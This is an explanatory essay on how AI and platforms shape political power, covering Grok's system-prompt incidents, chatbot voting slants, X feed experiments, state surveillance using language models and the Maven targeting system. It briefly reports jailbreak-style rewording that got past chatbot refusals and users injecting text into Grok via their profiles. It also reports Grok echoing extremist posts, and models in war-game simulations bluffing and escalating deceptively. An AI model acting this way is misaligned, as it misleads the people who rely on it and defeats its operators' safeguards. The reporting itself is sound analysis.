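A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, and the developer's choice of text affects its political answers. The developer then trains it further on what counts as a good answer, which can teach it, for example, to summarise several viewpoints instead of taking a side. Both steps take time and money, but anyone with access needs only minutes to rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. If the chatbot searches the web, its owner can also influence which sources it reads and cites. On a social network, the ranking rules determine which posts people see first.

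| Point of control | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Training data | usually very little |
| Further training | the company's stated aims, and the effects if someone tests for them |
| System prompt | the text, if the company publishes it, but not whether it is complete |
| Search sources | the citations, but not why the model chose them |
| Feed ranking | the resulting feed and, for X, some published source code |

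### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed at once because the replies had nothing to do with their questions, and the replies stopped within about a day. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed anything odd.

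xAI never said who had made the change or published its wording. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that person had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team watch for problems around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. That time, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

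The July episode was worse. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok's replies the same day and apologised that Friday.

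Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions made Grok echo extremist posts instead of refusing.

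This account doesn't explain everything. MS NOW quotes Grok claiming, the weekend before the update, that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" in Hollywood's major studios. Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, saying Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which would put the fault in the training.

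Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. xAI had been publishing its prompts since May, but the lines it blamed came in through a separate piece of code. No public evidence shows that Musk wanted these particular answers, and his complaint suggests that even an owner can struggle to get the slant he wants.

### Opposite advice in 2026

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American election races. It asked each model three times per race and insisted on one name. The reporter 林 (2026) writes in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, while Grok chose the Republican in 952 of its 1,038. Each model also refused more than 300 times.

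The two slants seem to have different origins. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats, but Grok made no choice in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. So GPT's preference is probably in the trained model, while Grok's depends largely on what it searches for and reads. (The comparison isn't clean, because the test without search also supplied the candidates' names.)

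IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that, with search on, 39% of Grok's answers cited a Christian conservative voter guide and 41% cited X. Musk also owns X, and a change in what circulates there could affect Grok's answers without anyone changing Grok. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or word fragments, that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may be harmless technical instructions, but while such text stays hidden, outsiders can't be sure that a published prompt includes everything a model has been told.

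Convovo used the interface for software developers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, although Parikh says simple rewording got around this. The results don't show that either company intended its model's slant. SpaceXAI has at least been open about wanting a different kind of chatbot. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson calls Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", which gives customers who read it a rough idea of what to expect.

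Some of Grok's strange answers come from users rather than from Musk, its owner. IBTimes UK reports that in August 2026 users got Grok to post false accusations against Musk by writing them in their profiles and asking it to repeat the text.

### Reordering the feed

X's users can read a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, or an algorithmic feed that reorders the posts and adds others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They ran the experiment without the company's help, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

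About 1,200 of them had used the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up somewhat more conservative than those who stayed. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed, and 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the effect was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party didn't change.

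Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. If so, letting users switch the algorithm off comes too late for many of them. But the researchers can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who don't.

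The two feeds differed only modestly in content, apart from news. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about a third of both. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

This could have happened without Musk ordering a conservative slant. The algorithm favours posts that get many likes and comments, and conservative activists may write more of those. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries before Musk bought the company in 2022. It used Twitter's own experiment, which had a control group of nearly two million accounts.

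In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts with several signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down in the feed. The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed the treated groups' feeds for the last seven days.

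Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American polarisation. They measured the shifts right after the experiment, so the effects may not have lasted.

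Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The time they spent there and how often they liked and reposted did not change significantly. An owner who reordered a feed in this way might therefore lose few users and little advertising, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss.

### Rules from Beijing and Washington

Governments can themselves limit what chatbots say. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require the output of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

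Metaxa and Engler report that Chinese models such as DeepSeek refuse an average of about 33% of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. It is harder for them to notice when an answer leaves out a massacre or a dissident's name, and counting refusals won't detect these omissions.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can undo some of the censorship. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the censored questions. Censored training data may be harder to correct. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models gave more pro-government answers to questions in the languages of countries with less press freedom. A government that controls its newspapers may therefore influence foreign chatbots without giving their developers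 any orders.

Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the model down. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, though they may prefer to train one model for all their customers.

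The order gives the government some power to define neutrality, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Its two requirements may also conflict. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. Correcting that bias could make a model more neutral but less accurate.

### Changes too small to notice

The crude changes to Grok didn't last because many users saw them at once, and a user who disliked the answers could go to a rival chatbot. Small changes are much harder for users to discover. With the shares that Gauthier and colleagues found, a reader of 100 posts would see about 17 conservative ones instead of 15. Even if the rules stayed the same, that number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

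√(100 × 0.146 × 0.854) ≈ 3.5 posts

To distinguish the two feeds with reasonable confidence, she would have to classify about 1,700 posts before the change and 1,700 after it. At 158 posts a day, the average in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, that would take eleven days each time. She would also have to start before she had any reason to suspect a change, and make sure the news hadn't changed in the meantime. Researchers can avoid these problems by collecting both feeds from hundreds of people at the same time.

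Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT about Senate races through volunteers' own accounts, before and after the November 2026 midterms. When users named the issue they cared about most, ChatGPT identified one candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). The share of answers to requests for voting advice that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

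This change may have innocent explanations. People don't need directions to a polling station after an election, and the researchers had to put their questions in the past tense. But someone who asked once in November had about a 1 in 18 chance of getting a recommendation, and no way of knowing that the chance had been far lower a few weeks earlier.

Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to ask chatbots the same questions every day or week, because nobody can go back and question last year's version. Their own project found that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, then returned to normal a week later. They can't say whether OpenAI caused this. Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT team did similar work on a larger scale in 2024, asking a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily. Standardised questions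 can still miss changes that affect only certain users, which is why the Princeton team used real accounts.

Competition between chatbots helps users who compare their answers. Grok and GPT recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, so anyone who asked both would soon see that at least one was an unreliable guide. But a voter who likes Grok's answers has little reason to check them against GPT's.

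Leaving a social network is harder than changing chatbots, particularly for politicians and journalists who have spent years gathering followers. If they leave, they have to start again elsewhere with a much smaller audience. If a senator criticises X's owner and her next posts reach fewer people, she can't tell whether someone changed the ranking or the posts were less interesting. She may decide to be more careful next time, even if nobody at X changed the ranking.

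## Watching a population: China's cameras and what language models add

A senator who thinks X is hiding her posts can still ask her supporters to meet in a town square. Whether they come depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. A government that can identify everyone in the square can make them expect worse consequences.

### Safety in numbers

Protesting alone is dangerous, so most people join a protest only if they expect company. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show how much a crowd's size can therefore depend on one person. Imagine 100 people. The first will go out whatever the others do, the second will go if one person is already there, the third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up in the square. Now suppose the police visit the second person that morning and she stays at home. The third person sees one protester where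 he needed two, so he stays at home too, and so does everyone after him, which leaves one protester instead of 100.

Real crowds are less fragile than this, because many people will need about the same amount of company before they join. But the example shows why a government gains so much from finding the early joiners. If it can stop people from finding each other, it doesn't have to arrest many of them.

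Surveillance can also deter protest without any police visits. If 10,000 people protest and the police can arrest 100 of them that evening, each protester has a 1% chance of arrest. If cameras record every face and software identifies them, officers can keep visiting protesters at home for months. Each person may then wait for more people to join first. In Granovetter's example, if everyone needs just one more person to join before they do, nobody starts. But repression can backfire, since a police visit may anger someone who would otherwise have stayed at home.

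### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for such effects in China. They matched 9,267 local protests, demands and threats, taken from news reports between 2014 and 2020, with a database of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition AI firms. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

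The researchers found that when unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A year after buying the AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is an early sign that the government needed fewer people on the street, although it still needed some people to work with what the software found.

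### Thunder as an experiment

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most facial recognition where there is the most unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When there are protests elsewhere in China, a prefecture's weather that day helps predict whether people will protest there too. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors, including thunder, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations.

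Police do not control the weather, so the researchers could test whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it where the police already have more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of the technology, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. A one-standard-deviation increase in a combined measure of software and cameras reduced the effect by more than half, but cameras without the software made no clear difference.

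The reduction of a quarter is uncertain. In the basic analysis, it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and its margin of error runs from practically no effect to a reduction of about half. It passes the threshold when the analysis adjusts for differences in population.

Although the weather is random, prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so something else about those that bought more could explain the result. For example, local governments that like new technology might be better run. If that were the explanation, AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies should also have reduced unrest, but it had no significant effect. Past unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather, and controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate. These checks don't rule out informers or quiet payments to people with grievances. A local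 government might also use more of these after a protest, and they leave no contract in a public database.

The unrest data come from news reports, so they miss any protest that police keep out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, are very similar to their own. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where the state watches the Uyghur minority especially closely.

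Laursen's explanation, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, is that people are less likely to protest in public when police can identify them more easily. This is plausible, but the study counted events and didn't ask people why they stayed at home, so its data can't distinguish fear from early arrests or a move to less visible kinds of protest.

Beraja and colleagues find that repression helped China's AI industry, though they don't claim that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A police force that buys the technology to control one city may therefore help improve it and make it more widely available to others.

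### Reading everyone's messages

Messages may reveal that someone plans to go to a public square before a camera can show her there. Governments have long been able to collect messages and search them for keywords, but someone still had to read the results, and a careful writer could avoid the keywords. A language model can classify a message by its meaning, even when the writer uses slang or hints, and can summarise what a person has written over several years.

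Suppose 1 million people each send 100 messages a day, and an average message is 30 tokens long. That makes

1,000,000 × 100 × 30 = 3 billion tokens a day

If a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens, it can process 100 million messages averaging 30 tokens each for $300. A person who spends a little under six seconds on each message gets through about 5,000 in a working day, so reading them all in a day would take 20,000 people. A better model would cost more, and the instructions and the model's replies would add to the bill, but even at much higher prices the model would be far cheaper than human readers.

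| Method | 1 million people, per day | 1.4 billion people, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $300 | $420,000 |
| Model at $1 per million tokens | $3,000 | $4.2 million |
| Model at $5 per million tokens | $15,000 | $21 million |
| Human readers | 20,000 readers | 28 million readers |

No government could hire 28 million people to read messages, but several could afford $21 million a day. The human readers would also be a risk to the government, because any of the 20,000 could warn a friend, talk to a journalist or quietly ignore a message from someone they felt sorry for.

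### 990 targets and 9,990 others

The model will make mistakes, and they matter more when targets are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the million people is a target, and the model is 99% accurate both for targets and for everyone else. It flags 990 of the 1,000 targets, but also 9,990 of the other 999,000 people, so only 9% of the people it flags are targets.

A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 980 targets and 100 others, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Running the same model again wouldn't meet that condition, because it would probably misread the same jokes. A human could do the second check, but then the government would need staff.

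A list that is 91% wrong is almost useless to a police force that has to justify each search to a judge. An abusive state may not mind the errors, because it faces few consequences for questioning an innocent person, who may also go home and tell her relatives to be careful.

The errors also weaken deterrence less than you might expect from the 91% figure. A dissident has a 99% chance of being flagged and anybody else has a 1% chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer. Deterrence would fail only if the system flagged so many innocent people that keeping quiet no longer protected anyone and people had little to lose by protesting.

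Even so, someone has to follow up the 10,980 names. If two officers spend a day on each person, that is about 22,000 working days, or a year's work for 100 officers. A government could manage this once a year for every million inhabitants. If the system produced a list that long every month, the visits alone would require 1,200 officers per million people.

### What the operators asked for

Much of the public evidence on how governments use language models for surveillance comes from American AI companies, because some of the people involved used their chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked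 for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk travelled. The proposal didn't define high-risk, so nobody could have measured the system's accuracy.

Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a government had used either system. The company thought individuals were using ChatGPT on their own initiative, rather than institutions adopting it. When other users asked who funded a critical account on X or who had organised a petition in Mongolia, ChatGPT found only public information, which didn't include the answers.

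OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a better idea of the scale. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators in a single province worked on online influence campaigns, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams apparently used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly open-weight models they ran themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't verify these claims either, though it found online activity that matched some of the reported operations.

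AI had not replaced the staff in these operations. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and the interrogation of a young woman whom police suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. According to the reports, some critics posted less or gave up. Several accounts the operators had attacked were still active when OpenAI checked.

By September 2026 there were signs that AI was replacing analysts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company says it found and disrupted that year. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), an intelligence office for religious affairs in China had shrunk from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another Chinese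 case, officials had Claude rate the political sensitivity of people's posts and then pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

Software developers may also lose their chance to refuse to build surveillance systems. The Standard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that a contractor for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design the software behind an intelligence-gathering system. A poor country that couldn't recruit or trust a team of engineers for such work may now need only a contractor with an AI subscription.

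Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper but hasn't changed whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The targets in the report include Tibetans, Falun Gong members, Hong Kong democrats and opponents of the Iranian government abroad, all of whom governments were watching long before Claude existed. But an office that can run thousands of investigations a month may eventually run out of its usual targets, and could then investigate people who previously weren't worth an analyst's time.

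Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. There has been little outside checking. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a commentary by three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, and notes that every case they discuss comes from Anthropic's own report. The researchers want AI companies to get better at disclosing such cases, refusing the work and preserving evidence.

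*The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to strengthen surveillance, suppress dissent before it spreads and automate censorship.

The company reports probably miss the most important systems. If an office uses Claude, an American company can monitor its use and close its account. The office can avoid both risks by running Qwen on its own computers. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from people who were careless or had no good alternative.

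### Burglars and missing children

Police use most of these tools for ordinary work. Beraja and colleagues note that governments also use AI to reduce crime, direct traffic and monitor the environment. Their count of security contracts includes "smart city" projects, so some of the software behind their results may have been used mostly for traffic. In London, the Metropolitan Police scan the faces of passers-by to find people on a watchlist, such as suspects wanted by the courts. Many residents presumably want their police to find burglars and missing children faster.

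A camera network that a city bought to catch burglars can also be used against protesters, though. It is already in place when a protest starts, and the police only have to add the protesters' faces to their watchlist. In a democracy, courts, journalists and elected councils can object to that. Where they can't, ordinary uses such as catching burglars still help the government, because they give people a good reason to accept the cameras.

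Gaps in the data are a more practical limit. The example of the million people assumes that the government can read all their messages. In China it can come fairly close, since the main messaging app, WeChat, isn't end-to-end encrypted. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a government has to break into one of their phones or persuade one of them to share it. People can also meet in person and leave their phones at home. But these precautions make a protest harder to join for anyone who doesn't already know the organisers, which still helps the government.

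### The data-broker gap

A democratic government can fill some of the gaps by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from their phone company. But many phone apps also record their users' locations, and some of this information ends up with data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. An agency that buys it from a broker may not need a warrant. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei calls this the "data broker loophole" and wants Congress to close it.

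The gap is older than modern AI, but the data used to be less revealing because somebody had to make sense of them. Suppose an agency wants to know which official is talking to a certain reporter. It could buy location records for a city and look for phones that were twice in the same café as the reporter's and spend their days in a government building. An analyst might need weeks for one reporter. An AI agent could repeat the search cheaply for every reporter in the country, and officials who knew about it would stop meeting them, even if the agency never punished anyone. (Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this kind of analysis.)

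The best-known proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Montana passed a similar state law in 2025. Opponents argue that it makes little sense to stop the police from buying data that any advertiser can buy, especially when they are looking for a kidnapper. But the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, and they could still get the data with a warrant if they showed a judge a good reason.

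Closing the gap would still leave the government free to analyse what people publish themselves, because it doesn't need a data broker to read public posts. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to help search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. This gave students who wanted to keep their visas a reason to stop posting about Gaza, whatever they had meant to say.

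## Planning: the US military's Maven system

Like police forces, armies collect far more images and messages than their staff can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the satellite company Maxar, which said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI do the first review. The data company Palantir became the main contractor after Google's staff protested and Google withdrew. The resulting software, Maven Smart System, now helps American officers decide what to bomb.

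### From a yellow box to a strike

Maven puts information from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box, and an analyst checks each detection. Officers used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. When a user selects a target in Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons available nearby, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. Once a commander approves, the order goes out through the same software, and analysts use new images to see what the strike hit.

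Much of the gain comes from bringing the data together. Drew Cukor, who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis, even if neither they nor the software got better at it. Maven's computer vision was mediocre when the Pentagon measured it. Air Force Times reports, from data published in 2024, that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. It may have improved since.

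Palantir later added language models. Officers can ask them questions in ordinary language, use them to search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and get suggestions for what to do next. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. For most of 2026 the main language model was Anthropic's Claude. People familiar with its use told the BBC that it helped identify potential targets and write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

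### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war's "time-critical targeting cell" with about 20 staff. The Iraq cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000.

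The comparison gives staff numbers but no figures for accuracy or civilian harm. The corps was also taking part in exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets that had no families living nearby. Probasco's team watched one exercise and interviewed people who had built or used the system, so the evidence comes largely from people with a reason to be proud of it. Satellites, networks and computers also improved in the two decades between the two cells. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and their employees aren't counted among the 20 people. AI probably doesn't account for the full hundredfold reduction in staff, but even a tenfold reduction would be large.

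Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims even more. In October 2026, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But in March he had said that the old way took 50 to 100 people six months, which is at least 13 times as much work as he described in October (interview replayed in Democracy Now!, *The AI War on Iran*). His company sells the software, and his figures are too inconsistent to use as a measurement.

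### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times the number possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding.

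The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images cited by Military Times show that a wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

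Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises their account. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a target list, but much of that work now took minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

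Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who say the site probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. On this account, more AI might have helped, because software could have found the school by comparing old and new satellite images. A simple internet search could also have found it. Sankar also disputes that staff relied too much on AI, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data, but it has since added tools that recheck old intelligence and have reportedly found some anomalies.

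These accounts are more compatible than the argument about them suggests. There is no public evidence that AI chose the school, and a slower campaign might have hit it a week later. But Maven let the military prepare a thousand targets at a pace that left people little time to examine any of them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the inquiry's findings.

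Evidence from earlier wars is thin. Maven reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm there increased afterwards, with no sign that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year, and the military keeps secret which strikes used the software. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, though detecting a vehicle is much easier than identifying the people in it. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

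### Predicting what happens next

Maven mostly speeds up the handling of information about the present. A strategist also needs to know what is likely to happen next. Researchers can test that skill by asking people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events, then comparing the answers with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% about an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

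ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty (lower scores are better). The institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued, give or take about a year. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025 against mostly human competitors. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so it is plausible that they match the best humans on questions of this kind.

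But the questions in these tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen by a certain date. A president who is considering a war needs to know what Iran will do if he attacks and what it will do if he doesn't. Only one of those forecasts can be scored, because he can't do both. AI could therefore be excellent at tournaments and still give poor advice about the consequences of a decision, and it would take years of decisions to find out.

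### Choosing against an opponent

Planning against an opponent differs from forecasting the weather because an opponent who guesses your plan will change his. The board game Diplomacy is a good test of this kind of planning. Seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a program that predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, chose a plan, and then used a language model to write messages that served the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Diplomacy is still simpler than war, because everyone can see every army, nobody rolls dice and the rules never change.

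In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model it was an accident.

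The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Their results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won three quarters of the others. An adviser's record in one kind of crisis may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do in a different kind.

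Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. These experiments were small and used models that companies have since replaced. No human took part in Payne's games, so the experiments don't show how a model would do against an experienced diplomat. But they do give a reason to doubt that a model that bluffs well will also stop escalating when it should.

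### The virtual Bismarck

Otto von Bismarck had that sense. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the king and his generals wanted to march on Vienna, but Bismarck persuaded them to make peace without taking Austrian land. Within five years he had united most of the German states under Prussia. Amodei imagines AI that could advise a country, group or individual at this level on diplomacy, war, research and economics. He writes that this "virtual Bismarck" could optimise the use of autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda, and would probably find other routes to power he hasn't thought of.

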